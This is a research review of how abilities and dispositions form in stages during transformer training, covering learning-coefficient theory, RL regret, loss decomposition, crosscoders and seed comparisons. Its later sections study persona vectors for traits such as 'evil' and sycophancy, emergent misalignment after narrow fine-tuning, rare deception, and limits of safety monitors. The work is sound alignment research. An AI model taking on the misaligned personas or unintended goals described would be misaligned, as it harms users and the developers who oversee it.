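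The best evidence that learning in stages does not require repeated data comes from Parley (2026), *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*. Parley trained transformers similar to GPT-2 to predict the last symbol of newly generated sentences from an artificial grammar. Even one of the grammar's many possible sentence structures allows about 10^16 sentences, far too many to memorise. The test loss still fell in clear stages, and Parley could calculate the height of each plateau from the grammar. The models first used only the last few symbols, then the hidden structure of longer and longer stretches.

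However, these stages are partly built into the data. The grammar has distinct levels, and each level gives weaker clues than the one below it. Such gaps in strength produce plateaus, but ordinary text may not have such clear gaps.

For larger models, there is better evidence about the order of learning than about jumps. *Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI must study how models train, reports that networks learn simple statistics before complex ones across model sizes and architectures. Language models, for example, match the overall frequency of tokens very early and soon learn which token tends to follow which. But a model can learn things in a fixed order without plateaus between them. The paper also suggests that networks may learn simple patterns first only because those patterns are frequent.

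### The trade between accuracy and complexity

The Bayesian theory gives a different reason for sudden change, which does not involve slow movement near a saddle. The trade-off that Carroll and colleagues used comes from the free energy, F, of a region of weight space, which is lower the more probable the region is:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here L is the loss at the best point in the region and λ is its LLC. With n examples, only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of L keep much probability. Their volume shrinks as (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of (1/n)^λ is the complexity term, λ ln n.

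Take a simple solution and a complex one, where the complex one has a loss lower by 0.001 and an LLC higher by 10. The complex solution wins once 0.001n exceeds 10 ln n, or n/ln n exceeds 10,000:

| Examples (n) | Cost of the simple solution's poorer fit (0.001n) | Cost of the complex solution's extra complexity (10 ln n) | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92.1 | Simple |
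| 100,000 | 100 | 115.1 | Simple |
| 117,000 | 117 | 116.7 | Complex, narrowly |
| 150,000 | 150 | 119.2 | Complex |

The switch near n = 117,000 is quite sharp because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 100,000 examples, the odds against the complex solution are still nearly four million to one. Its probability then rises from 10% to 90% between roughly 114,000 and 119,000 examples.

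Model size enters the formula only through any effect it has on L and λ. The approximation improves as n grows, but it omits some smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, which can move or even remove a switch when n is small.

A switch also requires the later solution to be more complex. If the solution with the lower loss is also simpler, it has the lower free energy at every n, so there is no earlier solution to switch from. The fall in the LLC during one stage of training in Hoogland and colleagues' language model therefore does not fit the theory well.

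The main objection is that gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling. If two solutions are far apart or separated by a ridge of high loss, the most probable region can change while the training run stays where it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and it may be why none of their runs went from the pentagon to the hexagon.

They reply that the same critical points shape both processes. If the LLC rises as the loss falls, then a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions should occur for large enough n.

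This reply is reasonable, but it makes the LLC a weak test of what caused the change. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics also leads from simple solutions to complex ones, so we would expect a falling loss and a rising LLC under either theory. Changing the size of the starting weights would be a more informative test, because it should shift the timing of a saddle-to-saddle transition without changing the two main terms of the free energy.

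*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) arrives at a similar trade-off by treating learning as data compression. The goal is to minimize the length of the rule plus the length of the data after the rule has compressed it. A crude shortcut is short to describe, but its mistakes add to the total with every new example, so with enough data a longer, more accurate rule gives a smaller total. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks followed the same path as an ideal compressor from simple features to complex ones. This supports the trade-off as a description of which solution a network learns from a given amount of data, but it does not show that the network will switch suddenly during a training run.

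### From loss to regret in reinforcement learning

The formula above applies to models that learn to predict data. In RL, a model instead learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, most of whom work at Timaeus, proved a version of the free energy formula for RL in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026).

They replace the loss with the regret, G, which is the average reward of the best possible policy minus the average reward of the policy in question. The examples are now whole episodes, each a sequence of observations, actions and rewards. In RL, the model's own policy generates these episodes and keeps changing. The theory corrects for this by giving an episode more weight if the policy under evaluation is more likely to produce it than the policy that actually did. The result is

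F ≈ nG + λ ln n

With a regret difference of 0.001 and a complexity difference of 10, the switch again comes near n = 117,000, now counted in episodes.

The theorem requires that no possible episode earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting position. This holds if actions have predictable results and the model can represent an optimal policy, but it can fail if an episode can earn more through luck. Solutions at intermediate plateaus are typically only locally the best, and for these the theorem has a further condition that researchers have to check case by case.

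Elliott and colleagues derive two predictions for ordinary RL training. The policy should move from plateau to plateau through sudden drops in regret, and the LLC should rise at each drop. Training should therefore progress from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

They tested this with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in a set share of episodes and in a random place in the rest. A 15-layer network controlled the mouse, and training made actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. In a typical run with two transitions, the policy went through three phases:

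1. The mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. The mean LLC estimate was 28.
2. It headed for the top-left corner and passed through the cheese if the cheese lay on the way. The mean estimate was 126.
3. It took a shortest path to the cheese. The mean estimate was 329.

At each transition, regret fell quickly while the LLC rose. These averages come from 25 runs, but the researchers chose the settings for those runs because they gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. At some other settings, the policy went straight from the first phase to the third. The stages therefore depend on the rewards and the mix of environments.

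The LLC also fell gradually late in the third phase, while the policy hardly changed. The network's representation of behaviour it had already learned was apparently still becoming simpler. Monitoring only the LLC would therefore detect a change even though the mouse behaved almost the same.

The second phase is interesting for questions about goals, because the mouse behaves as if it wants to reach the corner. Elliott and colleagues point out that if training had stopped there, the policy would have differed from what the designer presumably wanted. More generally, the theory favours a simpler but worse policy as long as

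δλ > (n/ln n) × δG

where δλ is how much simpler it is and δG is how much more regret it has. An unwanted policy can therefore last a long time if it rarely costs any reward. Suppose that two policies differ only in one episode in a thousand. Then δG is roughly a thousand times smaller than if they differed in every episode, and the switch takes more than a thousand times as many episodes.

The experiment is good evidence that an RL policy can change in stages, at least in a small world with 14,520 possible states, but it does not establish why. Elliott and colleagues say that how their theory relates to ordinary gradient-based training is still an open problem, and they present the theory as a source of predictions to test.

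### With millions of tasks and mostly new data

A frontier model learns many skills, so we need to consider how their transitions would combine. Suppose that each skill follows the two-part S-curve and that a skill accounts for a share p of the training signal. Its curve is then stretched in time by a factor of 1/p, so it reaches 10% at t = 3.5/p and 90% at t = 5.7/p. Suppose also that p is inversely proportional to the skill's rank, as is roughly true of word frequencies, so the hundredth skill has a hundredth of the first skill's share.

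The most common skill reaches 90% before the next one reaches 10%, so their transitions don't overlap. Later transitions overlap more and more. When the skill ranked 100,000th reaches 90%, the one ranked about 163,000th has just reached 10%, so around 63,000 skills are changing at the same time. Each skill still follows its own S-curve, but the total loss curve is smooth.

This assumes that skills are independent. If many skills depend on a part the model hasn't yet learned, they can all improve together when that part forms, as many predictions did when induction heads formed. A large model could therefore still have a few large transitions, probably early in training and in parts with very general uses.

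Saddle-to-saddle theory also predicts less distinct plateaus. The more patterns there are to learn, the closer together their strengths are likely to be, and self-attention with more heads has shorter plateaus. The free energy account instead predicts that each switch gets sharper relative to the amount of data. With a trillion examples and a complexity difference of 10, the rise from 10% to 90% takes less than 2% of n, compared with 4% in the earlier example. But an improvement in loss of only about 3 × 10^−10 is enough to justify the extra complexity. Most such switches would be far too small to see in the average loss, and gradient descent might not make them at all.

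A model can change abruptly even if it trains on most of its data only once. Neither the S-curve nor the free energy formula depends on repeated examples, and Parley's models learned in stages without them. Training this way does make grokking less likely, because a model that has not memorised its data has no memorised answers to discard. As Barez and colleagues note, the usual grokking experiments differ from language-model pre-training in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data. No study has yet shown that the quantitative results of those experiments carry over to pre-training.

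Fine-tuning also differs from pre-training in that the model already has most of the parts. In the two-part example, if u starts at 0.1 instead of 0.0001, it reaches one half at t = 1.1 and begins at more than a third of its top speed, so there is hardly any plateau. A new disposition that draws mainly on concepts the model already has could therefore begin to develop in the first steps of fine-tuning.

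## Do separate transitions remain visible in large-scale pretraining?

Most separate transitions are not visible in the loss curve. A few large changes early in pretraining are easy to see, but later ones are usually too small to show in the total loss. Researchers have looked for them by splitting the loss into parts, tracking a model's internal features across checkpoints, and repeating the same training run with different random seeds. They have found some abrupt changes and many gradual ones. The largest model in these studies has 6.9 billion parameters, and most are far smaller.

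### How jumps add up to a smooth curve

Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, each in a sudden jump that accounts for 0.1% of the total improvement in loss. If the jumps come at different times, the loss curve looks smooth. If the measured loss also fluctuates by about 0.5% of the total improvement, nobody could pick out a single jump, because it is a fifth of the size of the noise. But if 50 of the skills depend on the same component and the model learns them together when that component forms, the loss drops by 5% of the total improvement, which is ten times the noise.

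Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of language models on this idea. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, or "quanta", which a model either has or lacks. The model learns the most frequently used units first, and the k-th most common unit helps with a share of predictions

p_k ∝ k^(−(1 + α))

If every unit lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it helps, the loss remaining after n units are learned depends on the combined share of the units not yet learned. That sum is roughly proportional to n^(−α). This is a power law, the smooth curve researchers get when they plot language models' loss against model size.

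Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083 by comparing models of different sizes from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. With that value, the most common unit would account for about 8% of the total improvement, and only the first twelve would account for more than 0.5% each. After the first 1,000 units, slightly more than half of the improvement would remain, in steps of less than 0.005% each. A few early jumps might therefore stand out from the noise, but almost none of the later ones would.

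The theory works well on a task designed to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some of which came up much more often than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, while the average loss fell smoothly.

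Real text fits the theory less well. On some tokens, the loss drops at one particular model size, as it should if a single unit is responsible, but more often it improves at several sizes. This is consistent with the theory if most tokens depend on several units, but gradual learning would look much the same. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is learned in discrete units, and they accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Total loss could fall smoothly under either account, so a smooth curve doesn't show which is right.

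The original theory also treats skills as independent. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, added dependencies between them. In their version, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to how difficult it is given what the model has already learned, divided by how often the skill is needed. They trained a network on 64 puzzles similar to those of Michaud and colleagues, and found that the drop in the total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for the median puzzle.

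They then gave a network 32 puzzles that each combined a private part with a part shared between puzzles. On one puzzle, the loss fell partway when the network learned the private part, then stayed level until it learned the shared one. Learning a shared part could therefore make 50 skills arrive together. However, the data affect whether a network uses shared parts. In another experiment, when basic puzzles and the puzzles built on them came up about equally often, the network learned the basic ones first. When the puzzles built on them came up five times as often, the network learned most of those first, apparently without using the basic ones.

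### Sharp totals from smooth parts

The reverse can also happen, as *What needs to go right for an induction head?* shows with a method called clamping. Clamping fixes part of a network's computation in its finished form from the start of training, while the network learns the rest. The researchers used a two-layer model and divided the induction circuit into three parts: recording the previous token, matching the current token to an earlier one, and copying the answer to the output.

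With nothing clamped, the sudden drop in loss took about 200,000 training iterations. With the first part clamped, the drop still occurred but took only about 75,000. When the model had to learn only the copying, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau, and it fell almost as smoothly when the model had to learn only the matching. The abruptness thus came from the parts having to develop together.

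The parts also responded to different features of the data. Adding more kinds of images to tell apart slowed the matching, and adding more possible labels slowed the copying. Either change delayed the jump, so a researcher who saw only the jump could not have told which part caused the delay.

This is a problem for the plan to trace each transition to a subset of the weights. In ordinary training, slow learning in one part delays the others, so several parts may speed up at once with no single part accounting for the change. The finished ability was also spread across heads. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, because the weaker heads could compensate. A jump in behaviour therefore need not come from one particular part of the model, and searching for such a part could lead researchers to pick whichever component was easiest to measure.

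### Splitting the loss

A jump that is invisible in the average loss may be visible on a subset of the text. In the example with 1,000 skills, measuring the loss only on text that needs one particular skill would show the whole jump, but it is hard to know which text to choose.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method that does not require this knowledge. It is called POLCA, for "projection-oriented loss change allocation", and it has three steps:

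1. At intervals during training, find the directions in weight space along which the loss curves most steeply. Discard any direction along which movement did not reduce the average loss over the run.
2. For each token and each remaining direction, estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement in that direction. This is roughly the slope of the token's loss along the direction times the distance the weights moved along it, with a correction for curvature.
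3. For each direction, group together the tokens whose curves have a similar shape.

The second step matters because predicting one token may require several skills. The token's ordinary loss curve mixes their effects, but it may be possible to separate them if learning each skill moves the weights in a different direction.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a three-layer model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position in the answer, but not by whether the sum required carrying a 1. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% with POLCA. POLCA thus revealed the model learning to carry, which the loss on individual tokens did not show clearly.

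They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. For example, one group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups changed suddenly along their direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth.

The results are good evidence that an average can hide structure, but weaker evidence that the hidden changes are sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve speeds up most, and call it hidden if that point comes after the ordinary loss has levelled off. Even a very gentle curve has such a point. About 36% of POLCA's groups in the addition experiment had hidden breakthroughs, but this figure depends only on when learning sped up most, so it doesn't show how sharp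 the change was.

It is also unclear whether the method can be used on a large model. It requires very frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute on large models. In the addition experiment, the researchers took measurements every 20 training steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues think directions that take less compute to find would work almost as well, but they expect fewer checkpoints to weaken the signal.

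### Following features through pre-training

Another approach tracks features inside the model across training checkpoints. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to something recognisable in the text, such as a plural noun. Researchers often find features by training a second, smaller network to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time. If they train a separate network for each checkpoint, they can't easily match features between checkpoints. A crosscoder solves this by learning one shared list of features for several checkpoints. Each feature has a separate vector for each checkpoint, and the vector's length is close to zero where the feature is absent, so the lengths show when a feature forms and how strong it becomes.

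*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Feature directions also changed sharply around that step and ended up almost unrelated to what they had been before. They then rotated only gradually, and most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

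Step 1,000 is about 2 billion tokens into training, close to the start of the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found a jump in grammatical ability at a similar time. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters went from about 50% accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. These studies measured different things in different models, but together they make a good case that language models reorganise on a large scale early in pre-training.

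The evidence after this early period is mixed. Ge and colleagues measured the time from each feature's first appearance to its peak, and found that some features formed abruptly and others gradually. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Even if induction heads form in a short window, many induction-related features evidently form over a longer period.

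The spacing of the checkpoints limits what the study can show about sudden changes. Ge and colleagues used 20 checkpoints from before step 10,000 but only 12 from the rest of training. Over the last two-thirds of the run, the checkpoints were about 14,000 steps apart, or nearly 30 billion tokens. A feature that formed in 500 steps would look the same as one that took 10,000. Some features took several checkpoints to form, so the study can establish that gradual features exist, but not what share of the late features formed suddenly.

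Bayazit and colleagues also studied 1-billion-parameter OLMo and BLOOM models. In OLMo, grammatical accuracy rose in stages and mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. To see which features mattered at each stage, they estimated how much worse the model would do without each one. Early in training, the important features in Pythia tended to respond to particular word endings, such as "-ists". Later ones covered broader categories, such as prepositions. One feature, for the word "man", mattered after 1 billion tokens, hardly at all after 4 billion, and again at the end of training. A model can therefore change considerably inside while its score stays flat, and a monitor that treated every such change as a warning would raise many false alarms.

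### Training the same model again

A sharp change in a single run might be an accident. Michaud and colleagues noted that the sudden drops for some tokens in their own results could be noise, and that repeated runs would help settle the question.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. They used four tasks, including continuing a repeated string and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. For each run, they found the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token was correct.

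Models learned the string-repetition task at very different points in different runs, and some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The average over ten runs would rise much more gradually than any one of them. The jump is therefore real, but its timing is hard to predict from another run.

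Baherwani and colleagues also traced the jumps to attention. They took the attention patterns of individual heads from the checkpoint just after a jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. Inserting the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement, but no single head was enough. The researchers could locate the change in this group of heads only because they knew which prompt to test.

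The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, so "abrupt" here means within about 2 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of pre-training, but long compared with the jumps in toy models. Baherwani and colleagues also focused on single prompts because changing the prompt for a task slightly changed when the skill appeared. Even a narrow skill may therefore be a collection of smaller changes that happen at roughly the same time.

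Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used many more seeds but looked mainly at finished models. In one experiment, they trained small transformers on addition from 200 seeds at each size and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes the results had two peaks, with one group of models doing well and another badly. Someone training one model at each size might see a sudden leap because one run landed in the lower group and the next in the upper. Once models were large enough to learn the task at all, the chance of success rose fairly smoothly with size.

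Repeating a full pre-training run 80 times would cost too much for larger models, so Zhao and colleagues took existing Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model either learned to answer in the required format or failed almost completely, depending on the seed. The larger model learned the format every time. The original models already knew this format, so the experiment tests how they relearn it and is only indirect evidence about how abilities first form.

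Their experiment on English questions is more relevant to dispositions. The training examples fitted two rules for turning a statement into a question. One moves the main auxiliary verb, and the other moves the first auxiliary. Most six-layer models trained on the same mixture of data applied the first rule to every new sentence, but some always applied the second. Both groups had learned to form the training questions. Values might vary between runs in the same way, but the experiment shows only which rule each model ended up using, not how quickly it came to use it.

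### Is the jump only in the metric?

The best-known objection to all such jumps concerns how researchers score models. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities" in large language models, meaning abilities that were absent in small models and suddenly present in large ones. As Zhao and colleagues recount, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that these abilities are largely a mirage, because many of the scores gave no credit for partial progress.

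For example, suppose a test requires a ten-digit answer and counts it as correct only if every digit is right. If the model has a 50% chance of getting each digit right, and the digits are independent, it passes 0.1% of the time. At 70% per digit it passes 3% of the time, at 90% it passes 35% of the time, and at 100% it always passes. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a long failure followed by a leap. If the researcher instead adds up the loss on each digit, the leap disappears.

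This explains many of the reported cases, but apparently not all. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in one large benchmark stayed sharp under continuous measures. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) also describes later work in which jumps remained after the metric changed.

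Zhao and colleagues tested the objection by replacing accuracy with measures based on loss. For addition, they used the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously as the model improves. The results still had two peaks. So did the results for the multiple-choice questions, where a statistical test gave a probability below 0.1% that a single-peaked distribution would look so divided. In some cases, the loss revealed groups of models that did not show up in accuracy. The ordinary training loss of the same models had only one peak, so the division was specific to the skill.

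This is strong evidence that the difference between success and failure is not just a product of the scoring, but it doesn't show that each model went from failure to success suddenly during training. The Pythia runs are better evidence on that point, because Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability of the right token over time.

A steady rise in log-odds can look like a jump in probability, as in the two-part example, but it can't produce a large jump late in training. A model that guesses at random among about 50,000 tokens starts with log-odds of about −11 for the correct token. For the probability to go from 10% to 90% between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the log-odds must rise by 4.4. At that pace, the model would have reached 90% within about 3,000 steps of the start. If the jump comes at step 50,000, the log-odds must have risen more slowly before it.

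Some jumps therefore hold up, but the dispute also shows how easily a researcher can create one through the choice of test. A test that records only whether a model lied at least once in a long conversation would make a gradual change in honesty look more abrupt than it is.

### How large are the transitions that matter?

The founders of developmental interpretability anticipated much of this. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* includes a list of four "axes of failure", ways in which transitions could turn out to be a poor guide to what a network has learned:

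- *Too infrequent.* Large structures such as induction heads form in transitions, but the network acquires almost everything else gradually. The gradual features that Ge and colleagues found show that this is partly true, though nobody knows the proportion.
- *Too frequent.* Transitions happen almost constantly somewhere in the weights, and researchers have no good way to decide which ones deserve attention. If the quantisation model is right, this is what we should expect for most of pre-training.
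- *Too large.* Many transitions involve most of the network, so researchers have to interpret the whole of it again each time. The turn near step 1,000 looks like a case of this, but the founders cite evidence that networks mostly learn by moving in a small number of directions, which suggests that such cases are uncommon.
- *Too isolated.* Important structures form in transitions, but researchers cannot combine what they know about each structure into an account of the finished model. None of the studies here tests this, since each follows a few skills or lists features without explaining how they work together.

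The first two failures could both occur in the same run, even though they sound like opposites. Very large transitions might be rare while very small ones happen constantly.

Proponents of the agenda think that transitions form a spectrum of sizes and that researchers will find the largest first, because those change how the whole network computes. They put the formation of induction heads at the large end. At the small end they put the moment when a network starts to store a feature in directions that it shares with other features, as happens in toy models. Detecting small transitions should require finer tools, much as physicists need higher energies to study matter at smaller scales, so proponents do not expect researchers to find too many small transitions to study.

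This is reassuring for someone who wants a manageable list of events to study, but less so for a developer who wants to catch a bad value as it forms, because a transition too small to see would give them no warning. The proponents worry that there may be a few large transitions that are easy to find and very small ones that include everything relevant to alignment, with nothing in between. Finding the small ones might take a great deal of computing power or methods that do not yet exist.

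The evidence so far neither confirms nor rules out such a gap. POLCA and the Pythia seed comparisons reveal changes much smaller than the early reorganisation, so mid-sized changes do occur in small models. But the Pythia comparisons examined a skill chosen in advance, and POLCA needs checkpoints far closer together than developers usually release. No one has yet counted transitions by size in even one large pre-training run.

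Nobody has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining, so small-model results cannot fill in the missing numbers. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) is closer to pretraining because its networks saw each example only once, although the tasks were still simple algorithms. The networks did badly on both training and test data while they gradually developed useful internal features, and then they suddenly mastered the task.

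A disposition could affect many predictions or very few, and its effect on the total loss depends on that number, which may have little to do with how much harm the disposition could cause. A tendency to deceive in rare circumstances might affect one prediction in a million and still be the most important thing a model learned in a month of training. A measure of that one trait, such as the strength of a direction in the activations that tracks it, would be much more likely to detect the change than the total loss would.

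## Can a value or goal form at a single moment?

A model's behaviour can switch at a single training step, but this does not mean that a value formed at that step. Training might create a disposition by building a new circuit, by making the model favour a character it can already portray, or by changing many separate habits, each tied to its own kind of situation. Research on how models represent character traits mostly supports the second possibility, at least for chat models fine-tuned on bad examples. There is much less evidence about goals that models might acquire during long reinforcement learning.

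### Three accounts of how a disposition forms

According to the *new-circuit account*, a model acquires a value when training builds a mechanism that earlier checkpoints lacked, as it does with induction heads in small models. This can happen with goal-directed behaviour. Networks with random starting weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through RL, with no human games to imitate, so training must have built whatever steers them towards winning.

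That example comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which nevertheless favours a *selection account* for today's chat models. Pre-training text comes from many people and fictional characters, and predicting it well requires some model of their beliefs, aims and temperaments. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas. On their account, post-training picks out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it.

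In the strictest version of this account, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would write it. Suppose a model starts with odds of one in a million that the Assistant is reckless, and each example is 5% more probable from a reckless character than from a careful one. Each example then multiplies the odds by 1.05. The odds become even after about 283 examples, and the probability that the Assistant is reckless takes only about 90 examples to rise from 10% to 90%.

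This version explains why the same training answers can have different effects. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general, but the effect largely disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code. A well-meaning assistant would also write such code on request, so those examples aren't evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong, since post-training can also teach new things.

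The *habits account* comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed to explain human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the AI safety research centre CHAI, describes values as influences on decisions, strengthened by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. In an example from the forum post *Shard Theory*, a child reaches for a bright red disc, which turns out to be a lollipop. The reward strengthens the computations that led the child to reach for it, and they become active again the next time the child sees a red disc. A language model might similarly learn to admit mistakes in code and to flatter users in conversation, without a single trait producing both behaviours.

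*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes one intermediate view, in which post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. The resulting Assistant might have values that nobody intended.

The accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Timing | Location | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| New circuit | Perhaps a long plateau and then a fast change | Components that do not do this job in earlier checkpoints | Poor in advance, because nobody knows what to look for |
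| Selection | Change begins with the first relevant examples, in many situations at once | Directions that exist before the change | Good for anyone who has already found the right direction |
| Habits | Different situations change at different times | Many components with little overlap | Each change is small, and a test reveals only the habits it covers |

### When persona directions appear

The selection account requires the model to represent characters before post-training begins. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this on 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and repeated the analysis on another open model, Apertus-8B. They studied four traits: evil, sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous. At each checkpoint, they did the following:

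1. They gave the model a description of a character called Alex who has the trait, and another of an Alex with the opposite trait. The model then continued hypothetical situations, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet.
2. A second language model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and fitted the description.
3. They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is the persona direction.
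4. They added this direction to the activations while the model wrote about new, neutral situations, and measured how much more of the trait appeared. This is called steering.

Directions that worked were available after only 0.22% of OLMo's pre-training, and they still steered the finished chat model after supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL. In Apertus, the directions were present at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pre-training. The researchers ran random and shuffled controls, and scaled each push to the size of the model's activations so that checkpoints were comparable. Using a different scoring model gave almost the same directions.

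This is good evidence that the raw material for these traits exists long before post-training, but we can learn little from it about whether that material formed suddenly. Step 2 only works once the model can write coherently, so the measurement first becomes possible at 0.22%. The directions may have formed earlier, either quickly or slowly.

Later development looks gradual. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and, in a space with thousands of dimensions, close to 0 if they are unrelated. The earliest directions had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones, and later directions were steadily more similar to them. The traits also developed at different times. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, whereas steering towards humour still barely worked at the end of pre-training.

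The phrase "the evil direction" is also misleading, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three different ones from OLMo, using character descriptions, dialogues and stories. All three made the model's output more evil, but no two had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In Apertus, evil directions extracted before about 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model.

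### Representing a trait and acting on it

A direction for evil may help a model predict what villains say without making the model behave like one, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Steering OLMo with such a direction raised its evil score by about 13 points out of 100 on average, which suggests that the representation was there. Without steering, OLMo scored below 2 on neutral prompts, so it had hardly any tendency to act on that representation.

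A model may even represent a trait that it cannot coherently express. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied a direction associated with misaligned answers in the Qwen2.5 models. The base model's activations along this direction already distinguished misaligned from aligned answers, correctly ranking a pair with one of each about 89% of the time. But steering the base model along the direction mostly made its text incoherent. When the researchers instead added such a direction to another model that shared only its pre-training, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

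There are therefore at least three possible dates for the formation of a trait: when the model first represents it, when steering can first bring it out, and when the model first shows it without steering. The last matters most for a safety monitor, because an alarm triggered by the existence of an evil direction alone would have sounded continuously from the start of OLMo's pre-training.

### Does later misalignment reuse the same structure?

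Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. It is a useful test because the new behaviour goes far beyond the training data. If fine-tuning strengthens an existing persona, the structure behind that persona should be present before fine-tuning, and blocking it should prevent the broad behaviour.

Nadaf (2026) tested both predictions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model read each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. From these differences, Nadaf extracted a small set of directions for each of four subjects (code,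 medicine, finance and sports). The four sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random sets would. Most of the shared part was also distinct from directions for writing style.

Nadaf fixed these directions before any fine-tuning and then intervened on them:

- Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.
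- Adding them to the original model, which gave no misaligned answers by itself, raised the share to as much as 45.4% while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. A random push of the same size had no such effect.
- Removing them only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

This is much stronger evidence of reuse than finding a similar direction in a model that is already misaligned. However, the first intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on. Nadaf could not tell whether the intervention had removed something specific to misalignment or the model's general ability to portray a bad character. The experiment also began with a chat model, so it does not show whether the structure formed in pre-training or post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results make pre-training a plausible source,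 but they come from different models and a different method.

The answer also depends on how the developer fine-tunes. Nadaf used only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The rank of these additions limits how many independent directions of change they allow. Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on the same insecure code, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. With LoRA, 3.4% of the chat model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and its activations moved towards the misaligned persona. With full fine-tuning, 0.3% of the answers were misaligned, and the activations moved away from that persona.

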